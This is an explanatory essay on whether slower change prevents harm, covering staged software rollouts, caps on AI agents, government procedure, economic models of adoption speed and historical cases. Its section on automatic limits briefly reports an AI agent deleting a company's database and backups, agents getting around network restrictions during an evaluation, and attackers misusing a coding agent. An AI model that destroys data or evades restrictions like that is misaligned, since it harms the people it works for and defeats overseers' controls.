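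Rare faults are hard to detect in a small first group. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 machines in the first group crash in a normal hour, and the update makes one more machine in 10,000 crash. The company sees about 60 crashes instead of the expected 50, but chance alone often moves the count by seven, so the increase doesn't stand out. When the update reaches 10% of machines, the company sees about 600 crashes instead of 500, and chance moves that count by only about 22. The fault is then clear, but the update has already reached a million machines.

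Faults that lie dormant get through every stage, as Google's did in 2025.

### What the companies changed, and the emergency lane

CrowdStrike now releases its detection files in stages too, starting with a small test group, and lets customers choose when they receive them. It also made its software check how many values it has before reading them. Cloudflare announced in December 2025 that settings would go through the same gradual, health-checked release as its software. It also said that programs receiving a bad settings file should fall back to the last good one instead of crashing. Google promised to copy data worldwide more slowly so that it could catch errors on the way. Microsoft has required makers of Windows security software in its partner programme to release updates gradually since 2025.

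Companies often exempt urgent security updates from staging because attackers may start using a newly public flaw within hours, while machines waiting for the update are still exposed. Staging is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm from faulty updates than the delay causes through break-ins. With the hourly stages above, machines wait a total of 23.9 million hours: 9.9 million in the first hour, 9 million in the second and 5 million in the third. Suppose one urgent update in 5,000 would crash every machine. Releasing updates to all machines at once would then crash an average of 2,000 machines per update, while staging would crash about 20 if the first group reveals the fault. If a break-in does as much harm as a crash, staging is better unless attackers break into more than about one in 12,000 waiting machines per hour. If a break-in does ten times as much harm, the threshold is one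 in 120,000.

Attacks on a widely known flaw could reach that rate, so a complete ban on fast updates would be unwise. But emergency updates could go out in ten-minute stages, a compromise between a three-hour delay and none. This would delay the last customers by half an hour and catch the crudest faults, which have also been some of the most damaging. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers as soon as it arrived, so waiting ten minutes after sending it to 1% of them would have made the fault obvious. Cloudflare's December change broke websites within a minute or two.

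### Automatic limits on AI agents

Operators who stop approving each action often rely on limits of this kind instead. Claude Code lets an operator cap the turns or dollars an unattended job can use, and OpenAI's toolkit for building agents ends a run after ten turns by default. Claude Code's auto mode also acts as a small circuit breaker, handing control back to the user after repeated refusals. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, lets a shopper approve purchases as a batch by signing an instruction that can include a price limit and an expiry time. The agent may then buy without asking again.

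Most of these limits exist to control costs. When Anthropic added weekly limits for Claude Code subscribers in August 2025, it complained that some users ran the tool around the clock. A spending cap does slow an agent, but spending is only loosely tied to harm, and the tie weakens as models get cheaper to run. If an action costs two cents, a $50 cap allows 2,500 actions. If the price of running the model falls to a tenth, the same cap allows 25,000. The fund company's limit in 2010 failed similarly, since 9% of the volume meant more contracts as the volume rose.

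Caps are weakest against single disastrous actions. The agent that deleted a start-up's database and backups in nine seconds in April 2026 would have stayed within almost any cap on turns or spending. A separate rule for deletions, such as a speed bump that keeps deleted data for a week, could have prevented the loss. Many storage services offer this, and it works whether a person or an agent gives the command.

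People can also get round limits by adding accounts, just as the halibut fleet added boats. In November 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese state-backed group that had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did most of the work, often sending several requests a second, and people stepped in for only a handful of decisions per attack. Ordinary usage limits did not prevent this. Anthropic detected the activity, spent ten days working out its extent and banned the accounts as it found them. Agents may also break limits themselves, as OpenAI's did in 2026 when they got around network restrictions during an evaluation. A cap enforced by the agent's own machine is therefore less reliable than one enforced from outside by a bank or cloud provider.

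There is little evidence that these limits reduce harm. Kohli's simulated markets became calmer with an automatic brake on the agents' trading, but that result also reflects two other measures. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the damage done by capped and uncapped agents doing the same real work. A firm could start to supply one by logging how often its agents hit a cap and what they were doing at the time.

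### Compared with human approval

| Limit | What triggers it | What it bounds | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Every action on the list | Approvals per operator per day | Batch approval, more operators, hurried clicking |
| Circuit breaker | A measured quantity crossing a threshold | How far things move before a pause | Badly placed threshold, or harm that nobody measures |
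| Speed bump | Every action of one kind | How soon each action takes effect | Exemptions, or a delay too short for anyone to use |
| Staged rollout | Every release | Reach before a fault shows | Dormant faults and emergency lanes |
| Cap on an agent | A count reaching its maximum | The total of whatever it counts | Counting the wrong thing, or extra accounts |

In the containment formula, a circuit breaker removes the time people need to decide to stop. Knight Capital had no automatic stop in 2012, and its senior staff watched losses grow for 45 minutes. A staged rollout lengthens the correction window by reducing the propagation rate, which human approval does not do. But the extra time helps only if someone uses it. The trading halts of August 2015 repeatedly gave people five minutes, but nobody had arranged for the market to be in better order when the halts ended.

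A staged rollout can limit damage in place of human approval, as the company from the section on outages illustrates. People there approve 20 changes a day, and one change in 5,000 can bring down the service, so the company has one failure in 250 days, which reaches every customer. If AI agents release 200 changes a day through a staged rollout, the company has ten failures in the same period, but each reaches only 1% of customers. The total damage is a tenth as great, even though the company makes changes ten times as fast.

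That holds only if every fault shows in the first group. If one fault in ten stays dormant until the change has reached every customer, nine failures each affect 1% of customers and the tenth affects all of them. The total is then 109% of the customer base over 250 days, slightly worse than with human approval alone. The outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Microsoft all came from dormant faults, so one in ten may not be too pessimistic for the most serious failures. A company that used both limits, releasing 20 approved changes a day in stages, could expect about 11%.

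## Do slow procedures in government and other institutions prevent harm?

Governments built procedural friction, meaning steps that take time or effort, into their decisions long before exchanges and software companies did. In many countries a bill has to pass two chambers, and some changes need a supermajority, such as two-thirds of the votes. A US agency normally has to publish a draft regulation, invite public comments and answer the important ones before issuing the final version. EU consumers who buy something online have 14 days to change their minds. Two officers have to turn their keys together to launch an American land-based nuclear missile.

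Second chambers and supermajority rules are meant to stop a narrow or excited majority. Officials can learn from public comment what they have missed, a cooling-off period lets a mood pass, and a two-person rule stops one careless or malicious person from acting alone. All of these except the cooling-off period depend on somebody using the time to look, object or refuse.

The classic defence of slow procedures is in the *Federalist Papers*, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. Hamilton wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit", because disagreement encourages people to deliberate. He thought it was worth losing a few good laws to prevent a number of bad ones. But he wanted a single president partly because one person can act quickly, and he opposed supermajorities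 for ordinary business. He warned that people feel safe when a minority can block decisions, and forget "how much good may be prevented, and how much ill may be produced".

### Handgun waiting periods

The effect of a second legislative chamber is hard to test because countries rarely add or remove one. Handgun waiting periods, which typically last two to seven days, are easier to test because many American states have adopted or dropped them at different times. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) covers every change to these laws between 1970 and 2014.

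"Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths" compared the change in gun deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with the change in other states over the same years. It estimated that waiting periods reduced gun homicides by 17%, or about 36 a year in an average state. It also estimated a 7% to 11% fall in gun suicides, but that result disappeared when the analysis allowed each state its own long-term trend.

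States that choose waiting periods may differ from others in ways nobody measured, such as policing. Luca and colleagues therefore looked separately at the federal Brady Act, which from 1994 required background checks on handgun buyers and a five-day wait for them. The act imposed a delay on 19 states that had not chosen one. Gun homicides there again fell by 17% relative to other states, and homicides by other means did not change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched weapons.

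The federal five-day wait to buy a handgun existed only to give police time for a background check. When a computer system made the check almost instant in 1998, the federal wait ended and many states dropped theirs, although the delay itself seems to have been saving lives. A firm that automates its reviews could lose a useful delay in the same way.

Later studies agree more about suicide than about homicide. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) included delays caused by licensing and found 2% to 5% fewer gun suicides, but no significant change in homicides. *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership and Homicides* (Koenig and Schindler, 2018) studied a six-month surge in gun buying that began in late 2012. Handgun sales rose less in states with purchase delays, and homicide rates there were 3% lower. The true effect on homicide could therefore be well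 below 17%.

*The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026) is the longest study, covering six decades of county records. It estimates that waiting periods cut gun suicides by 12%, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people, and that longer waits prevent more. The finding that waiting periods reduce gun suicides is more credible than the estimated size of the reduction. The study also reports 14.4 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 among white Americans, which is hard to reconcile with such a small overall decline. Suicides by other methods rose by 12.6% after states repealed their waiting periods, which suggests that something other than the repeals was raising suicides in those states.

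Buyers can also avoid a waiting period by driving to a state without one. Arnold and Priestley found that waiting periods cut gun suicides by about 5%, with the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from such a state, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate.

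Waiting periods for gun purchases work because anger and despair often pass within days, even if nobody investigates anything. A faulty AI system does not improve by waiting, so the gun studies are better evidence for delaying hurried decisions than for delaying AI systems. Since October 2024, for example, UK banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud, which gives a frightened customer time to realise that a caller claiming to be the police was lying.

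### What procedure costs

*The Procedure Fetish* (Bagley 2019) makes the best-known case against procedural friction in US government. Bagley, a law professor, thinks lawyers overstate how much procedure gives government legitimacy and protects it against special interests. Each requirement looks reasonable alone, but the same few managers have to satisfy all of them. Delay gives opponents time to lobby, raise money and wait for the next election. About one in three court challenges to agency actions succeeds, so agencies work to protect their rules from lawsuits or weaken them in advance. These burdens fall on whoever wants to change something, so they protect the status quo.

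The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) must clear every significant regulation. Bagley puts its staff at about four dozen people, who review between 415 and 831 actions a year, or roughly 9 to 17 each. OIRA's deadline is 90 or 120 days, but some rules have stayed under review for years.

One of these rules limited silica dust, which damages the lungs of people who cut stone and concrete. A government research institute recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air in 1974. The workplace safety regulator adopted the same limit in 2016, so the 42-year wait did not improve it. The regulator estimated that the rule would eventually save more than 600 lives a year. OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, held the draft for two and a half years. Procedure explains only part of the delay, because the regulator worked on the rule intermittently.

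Some scholars doubt that procedure has slowed agencies much. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted regulations over several decades and found that agencies still issued many, fairly quickly. Bagley replies that the complaint about slow procedure concerns the few rules with large economic effects, and that agencies may issue several weak rules instead of one strong one.

Slow procedures also burden the public. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, calls excessive paperwork and waiting "sludge". The government estimated that federal paperwork took Americans 9.78 billion hours in 2015, or about 30 hours per person. In *Administrative Burden* (2018), Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan argue that such burdens are hardest on people with the least money, education and spare time, and that politicians sometimes use them to shrink a programme without openly cutting it.

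Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li studied areas where the Social Security Administration had closed a local office. The number of people receiving disability benefits nearby fell by about 16%, most sharply among applicants with little education and low earnings. In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some people on Medicaid, public health insurance for those on low incomes, to report 80 hours of work a month. About 18,000 lost their cover. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues compared the people affected with other age groups and neighbouring states and found no rise in employment. More than 95% of those affected already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

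Two-person rules can also waste time. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give medicines in an Australian children's hospital. When the hospital required a second nurse to check a dose, the check did not reduce errors, and the second nurse usually knew the first nurse's answer before checking.

### Waiting and effort

Procedures slow people down partly by making them wait a set time, however clever or well equipped they are, and partly by requiring effort, such as finding the right form, drafting an argument or gathering documents. AI removes much of the effort but does little to shorten the wait.

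| Procedure | Where the delay comes from | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Handgun waiting period | A fixed number of days | Nothing |
| Second chamber | Another debate and vote | Drafting is faster, but the vote is not |
| Public comment | A fixed period, then reading and answering | Writing costs almost nothing, so the reading piles up |
| Lawsuit or complaint | Drafting, then a queue | Drafting costs almost nothing, so the queue grows |
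| Two-person rule | Getting a second person to agree | Nothing, unless an AI agent may be the second person |

### Floods of AI-assisted submissions

Researchers have measured this best in US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For two decades, about 11% involved someone without a lawyer. In the 2025 financial year the share reached 16.8%, or 41,490 cases, compared with an average of 23,210 before AI. Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers, mostly in types of case where drafting is the main task, such as civil rights and consumer credit. Patent and securities cases hardly changed. Each self-represented case also generated more motions, responses and orders, so by mid-2025 the total number of these documents per court was 158% above its old level.

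AI detection software flagged 18% of the complaints that Shah and Levy sampled from early 2026, and almost none from before 2023. *The New Pro Se*, which analyses about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise in self-representation. These findings don't prove that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* notes that AI detectors are unreliable, and that filings started rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, while household debt was growing. Self-represented filings also rose by nearly 13% around the Great Recession, according to MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, but the recent rise is about 79%, so economic hardship alone is unlikely to explain it.

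Self-represented litigants have had similar results in court since AI made drafting easier. Judges dismissed about 60% of their cases before AI and 63% since, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and fewer than 1% of these litigants won in either period. If the effort of drafting had mainly kept out weak claims, the new cases should have done much worse. AI may have made some weak claims look better on paper, but the figures suggest that the effort had screened out people who lacked patience or schooling more than people with weak claims, as Herd and Moynihan would expect.

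Courts still have to read every filing. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes a Minnesota man who used ChatGPT and Claude to refile a dismissed lawsuit with 50 additional documents. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed it again, ordered staff to shred anything else the man sent, and called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI to draft rulings, sending simple cases to lower-ranking judges, or creating a lower tier of court that decides the simplest cases mostly with AI. The first and last would shorten the queue by cutting the time people spend on each decision, as software firms have done with code review.

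Other institutions have met similar floods:

- Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had risen fivefold by September 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*. Chen cites the researcher Chris Schmitz, who credits ordinary people who could not have completed the forms before. Complaints about credit reports had been climbing for years, so AI is probably not the only cause.
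- Chen also cites an analysis in *Nature* by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, which found that applications to a dozen research funders had grown by 57% since 2022.
- The US National Institutes of Health now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead scientist. It introduced the limit in September 2025, after one scientist had submitted more than 40 in a single round.
- In October 2025 the preprint server arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere.

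The six-application limit replaces the lost effort with a cap per person, which, as with AI operators, does not cap the total.

Public comment on regulations is a more doubtful case. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) reports that published comments on federal rules rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 to 1.52 million in 2016–2025. Much of that growth came before chatbots, and a few rules that attracted organised campaigns account for most of the comments. Until September 2026, people could also inflate the count without writing the comments. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) shows that the website's form asked anyone attaching a file how many people it represented, accepted any number up to 999,999, and added it to the public count. In a test, one rule's count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The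 government has since removed the question.

Agencies are also trying AI in rulemaking, and former officials warn that courts may overturn the resulting rules, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) expects AI to improve how justifications look but not the decisions themselves, unless agencies' incentives change. If agencies use AI to answer comments that AI wrote, the fixed comment period will still delay the rule, but perhaps nobody will use that time to think about it.

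### The same procedures slow the correction

Governments usually correct harms by passing laws or issuing orders, which have to go through the same procedures as any other change. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass or repeal anything, and people need a year to notice that a law is harmful. A harmful law then does damage for three years. If the legislature could repeal it in a month, the damage would last 13 months. The slow legislature does less damage overall only if its procedures stop at least 64% of the harmful laws that a fast one would pass, even without counting the good laws it delays.

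When a harmful product needs nobody's approval, slow procedures only prolong the damage, from 13 months to three years. The *Federalist Papers* are concerned mostly with harm from legislation, which a slow legislature does hold back. Firms can release new AI systems without legislation, so a slow legislature delays only the response to them.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that lawmakers act too slowly to keep up with AI. He compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like giant in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He accepts that governments are often right to use their grave powers slowly. He also fears that AI will produce new medicines faster than drug regulators can assess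 them.

Public comments that take little effort to submit can further delay a correction. In June 2025 the air pollution authority for the Los Angeles area voted on a rule that would set fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. It had spent nearly two years preparing the rule, which its staff estimated would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths. The board normally receives a handful of comments on a proposal, but on this one it received more than 20,000 opposing messages through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaigning platform. The board rejected the rule by seven votes to five, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*.

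The evidence doesn't fully support that headline. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI, about 40 local governments also opposed the rule, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. But when the authority contacted about 175 of the supposed senders, only five replied, and three of them said they had not written to it. The authority is considering a system that checks whether a commenter is human, according to Planning Magazine.

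AI can also help people push a slow agency to act. In Vermont's federal court, self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in the 2024 financial year, The Decoder reports. Nearly all the growth came from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration service to decide their long-delayed applications. Online guides recommended drafting the request with Microsoft's Copilot.

### When friction helps

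The evidence supports slow procedures when a harm is hard to undo and something useful happens during the delay, as when a gun buyer's anger passes. A fixed waiting period is better than a difficult form because it treats rich and poor more equally and AI can't shorten it. The wait also has to apply everywhere people could go instead, or they will cross the border to avoid it.

Corrections should be faster than the changes they correct. Amodei would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires years of testing before a new airliner can carry passengers but can ground aircraft quickly. When a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight on 5 January 2024, the agency grounded 171 of the aircraft the next day. It could do so because US law lets agencies skip public comment in an emergency. Congress had to pass that law only once, and officials can now use the power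 within hours. Amodei's proposed power to block AI models would cover only four specific risks and include protections against political favouritism.

Officials still have to be willing to use such a power. After a 737 MAX 8 crashed in October 2018, the same agency left the model flying for more than four months, until a second crash killed 157 people.

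## When does going slower pay, in theory?

After the first 737 MAX crash, the Federal Aviation Administration kept learning about the aircraft while passengers flew in it. Grounding it would have let investigators learn at less risk, but airlines and passengers would have lost the use of it. Economists have modeled this kind of choice, in several cases with AI in mind. In these models, a delay is worthwhile only if people use it to learn about a harm or reduce it.

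People can learn about a technology by using it or by waiting. Using it shows what goes wrong in practice, but any damage may be impossible to undo. Waiting gives people time to run tests and notice side effects that appear slowly, but they go without the benefits in the meantime.

### A two-year example

Suppose an education ministry can give every school an AI tutor. The tutors would bring $10 million a year in benefits, but there is a 20% chance that they would also damage children's learning, at a cost of $40 million a year. The ministry can't withdraw them once schools have reorganised around them. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give AI in secondary schools as an example of a use that may be irreversible. To keep the sums simple, only two years count, and a dollar next year is worth as much as a dollar now.

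If the ministry introduces the tutors at once, it can expect to gain 10 − 0.2 × 40 = $2 million a year, or $4 million in all.

If the ministry waits a year to run tests, it gains nothing that year. Suppose the tests have a 50% chance of detecting that the tutors are harmful if they are. In the second year, there is an 80% chance that the tutors are safe and bring in $10 million. There is a 10% chance that they are harmful, the tests miss it and the ministry loses $30 million. In the remaining 10% of cases, the tests detect the harm and the ministry never introduces the tutors. The expected gain is $8 million − $3 million = $5 million, so waiting is better.

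The general rule follows from a model in Gans (2025), *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*:

> Wait if chance of harm × chance that waiting reveals it × (damage − benefit) > benefit − chance of harm × damage

The left side is the loss the ministry avoids in the second year, here $3 million. The right side is the gain it gives up in the first year, here $2 million.

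| Chance that a year of tests reveals the harm | Expected gain from waiting | Expected gain from starting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2 million | $4 million |
| 20% | $3.2 million | $4 million |
| 33% | $4 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $4 million |
| 100% | $8 million | $4 million |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile when the tests have less than a one in three chance of finding the harm, or when the harm is unlikely enough. If the tests have a 50% chance of finding the harm, the second limit is a chance of harm below about 18%.

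The result depends on the ministry being unable to withdraw the tutors. If the ministry could remove them as soon as the tests revealed a problem, it should introduce them at once and test while children use them. It would then expect $2 million in the first year and $5 million in the second.

### When only use reveals the harm

The ministry could learn from tests without putting a tutor in any school. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly assume that people learn about AI's dangers over time, however widely they use it. Gans calls this "lab learning" and doubts it applies to many of AI's harms. Drug companies can test a drug before selling it, but Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, points out that the costs of misinformation or disrupted education are hard to assess until people use AI in the real world.

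In the version where people learn only by using AI, Gans makes the chance of discovering a harm equal to the share of people using the technology. If the ministry could withdraw the tutors, it should accept more risk in order to learn. If it could learn nothing, it should introduce them only if the chance of harm were below 25%. If a full trial would reveal any harm within a year, it should introduce them at any chance below 40%, because it could then withdraw them.

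If the ministry can't withdraw the tutors, its best option is to put them in two-thirds of schools in the first year and in the rest only if no harm appears. The expected gain is about $4.7 million, compared with $4 million for all schools at once.

| | People can reverse the adoption | People can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| They learn from use | Adopt faster | Slower if they would have adopted anyway, sometimes faster if they wouldn't |
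| They learn from tests or time alone | No change | Slower if they would have adopted anyway, otherwise no change |

The "sometimes faster" case arises when a technology looks slightly too risky to adopt. If the chance of harm were 26%, a ministry that expected to learn nothing would refuse the tutors, but one that could learn from using them should try them in about half its schools.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late (2026)* applies similar reasoning to a firm choosing between deploying AI fully, running a pilot and waiting. A firm that waits can still adopt later, but it learns nothing about how AI would work in its own business. A pilot costs something, but it also lets the firm learn this.

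### Why fast-growing technology may call for slower adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman look at a whole economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some industries can't switch back. An industry should adopt the technology when:

> extra output now > chance per year of disaster × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance of a disaster in the first year is therefore about 1%. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming, and after 20 such years the chance that one is coming has fallen to about 8%. More industries should adopt the technology as the risk falls, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage.

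In this example, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. More capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so faster growth raises the potential loss. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters less by comparison. When the damage is small compared with what the technology produces, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner. The figures are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution about their conclusions.

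Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Industries may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-generated disinformation might be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A single tax on all uses of AI would delay adoption in every industry but couldn't change the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can do better than leaving firms alone if it lets low-risk industries adopt freely and bars the riskiest from adopting until a set date.

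### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo, the economists who quote Butler, model a case where evidence about a technology arrives both as a firm scales it up and as time passes. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale up, and it can never scale back down. The technology is either good, so that society gains more the further it spreads, or bad, so that society loses more. Nobody knows which at the start. The firm sees all the evidence the regulator sees and perhaps more.

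A firm may expand too readily if it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. Suppose the company that sells the AI tutors receives the full $10 million if they work but bears only a third of the $30 million net loss if they don't. Looking at one year alone, it would want to expand whenever the chance of harm was below 50%, while the ministry would want to expand only if it was below 25%.

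The regulator can tax the technology, cap it or do both. But it doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly how far the firm's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that leaves society best off in the worst case that the firm's knowledge and motives could produce.

They propose an adaptive speed limit. Using only its own evidence, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it ran the firm, and forbids the firm to go further. Below that cap, the firm pays no tax and decides for itself how far to scale up.

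> Most the firm may add now = level the regulator would choose on today's evidence − level already reached

In the tutors example, where people learn from use, the cap would be two-thirds of schools in the first year. It would then rise to all schools if no harm had appeared, or stay at two-thirds if some had.

The first theorem is that no rule gives a better guarantee than a speed limit. The regulator can't promise society more than the regulator could achieve by running the firm itself, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. The speed limit always achieves at least that much. If the firm reaches the limit, it does what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it has probably seen bad news or wants to be able to stop later. Society suffers more from the harm than the firm does, so society gains even more from the firm's caution.

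The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. It might announce one rule and later, knowing more, prefer another. A firm that expects this may change its behaviour now to influence the next rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that has the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace. The cap moves, but the rule for moving it stays the same. Some other rules have an equally good guarantee but in effect reward the firm for scaling up towards the cap. The regulator would later want to remove that reward so that a firm that saw danger would be free to stop early.

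Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), considers only learning by use and arrives at a fixed tax combined with a hard limit on how much a firm may experiment. Learning by waiting adds the reason to limit how fast the technology grows as well as how large it gets.

Irreversibility matters as much here as in the tutors example, because it makes learning by use risky. It applies to some AI more than others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

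The regulator also has to observe how far the technology has scaled and enforce a hard cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their guarantee is only as good as the regulator's own evidence, which is a serious weakness if a company can redact the most informative parts. The cap may also hold back a firm that has good private reasons to think its technology is safe. The model has only one firm, so it doesn't cover a rival in another country that ignores the cap.

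Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider using the delay to reduce harm, for example through safety research or new laws. A bad technology can then become good over time, though more slowly at larger scale. The adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this case. They don't conclude that governments should impose one now, and in June 2026 they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments looked premature in hindsight.

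### How going faster can lower total risk

Delay is not always the cautious choice, because people may already be living with something dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study the chance that human civilisation ever suffers a catastrophe it can't recover from. If each level of technology carries some danger for as long as people remain at it, then:

> Total risk = danger per year at each level × years spent at that level, added up over all levels

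If technology advances twice as fast, people spend half as long at each level and face half the total risk. Stopping would be the worst choice, because people would face the same danger every year until the catastrophe happened. Faster growth also makes people richer, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, a ten-year leap forward raises the chance of long-term survival by 0.7 percentage points, from about 65%. They conclude in a later version of the paper (2025) that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may well be high.

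The argument is weaker if the danger comes from advancing itself. If doubling the speed doubles the danger per year, total risk stays the same, because the dangerous period lasts half as long. If doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous, total risk doubles. AI could fall into this second case if changes came so fast that people had no time to fix one mistake before the next.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that all technologies speed up together. If dangerous ones advance faster than protective ones, total risk can rise. They don't oppose rules on risky uses of technology, since much of their case for growth is that it brings strict safety policies sooner.

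Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines both kinds of danger for a frontier AI laboratory. During a pause in development, the existing models remain dangerous, but safety research can make all later models safer:

> Value of a month's delay = share of later danger that a month of research removes × danger still ahead − danger from existing models that month

Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If safety research continues at its usual rate, a month's delay helps most at the start and stops being worthwhile after about month 16. By then, existing models are dangerous and little future danger remains for research to reduce. If the research achieves nothing, a delay of any length only adds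 risk. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, and Gan's figure comes from assumptions.

### Human working pace and the best cap

Biology and staffing determine how fast people work, and neither changes with evidence about a technology. Suppose the ministry's staff can set up tutors in only half the schools each year, and people learn about the harm only by using the tutors.

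| Rollout | First year | Second year | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | All schools | All schools | $4 million |
| Best cap | Two-thirds | The rest, unless harm has appeared | $4.7 million |
| Human pace, and staff stop if harm appears | Half | The rest, unless harm has appeared | $4.5 million |
| Human pace, and staff carry on regardless | Half | The rest | $3 million |

Human pace can happen to be close to the best cap, as in the third row, but nothing keeps it there. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, adoption should take 40 to 60 years, far longer than the five to ten years forecast for Indian companies. The two figures measure different things, but even slow organisations could adopt a technology with severe and irreversible harms much too quickly.

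Human pace slows safe uses as much as dangerous ones. If the ministry knew that the tutors were harmless, it would lose $5 million by reaching only half the schools in the first year, and it would learn nothing useful. When staff time is short, a firm will probably approve its most profitable uses first, and those may be the most harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman found the same problem with a single tax.

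Unlike a formal cap, an approval step works even if nobody can estimate the chance of harm. But somebody still has to act on bad news. In the table, moving from human pace to the best cap gains the ministry less than $0.2 million, while having staff who stop when harm appears gains it $1.5 million.

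## Has slower change led people to correct its harms?

In the AI tutor example, the ministry benefited most from staff who stopped when harm appeared. Premise 6, that people use the extra time to find and fix harm, assumes that real institutions behave like those staff. Many earlier technologies took years or decades to spread, which gave people the kind of time a slower pace of AI would.

The British historian of science David Collingridge, in *The social control of technology* (1980), gave a reason to doubt that the time would help. While a technology is new, nobody can predict its social effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the bad effects show, the technology may be part of "the whole economics and social fabric" and very hard to control, he writes in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*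 (2018). The online shop in the first section faces a small version of this Collingridge dilemma, since a wrong delivery charge is easy to fix until forty later changes depend on it. Collingridge advised people to rely less on prediction and to choose options they can reverse.

On this view, slow change helps only if the harm shows before people come to depend on the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that the dilemma has been less of an obstacle than its strongest versions suggest. Governments did clean up cars, though only after millions of dirty ones were on the roads. The article considers such a late correction a success only where nature can survive the delay. It finds risks hardest to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. AI seems to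 fit both descriptions.

### Warning, wide use and action

Three dates make it easier to compare cases: when someone first gave a credible warning, when use became widespread, and when an authority took effective action.

| Case | First credible warning | Wide use | Effective action | Warning to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, UK | 1898 | Over 100 products by about 1900 | Ban, 1998–99 | About 100 years |
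| Leaded petrol, US | 1922 | By the mid-1930s | Federal limits, 1973 | 51 years |
| Ozone-depleting gases | 1974 | Before the warning | Treaty, 1987 | 13 years |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | 1960 | From 1957 | Withdrawal, late 1961 | Over a year |
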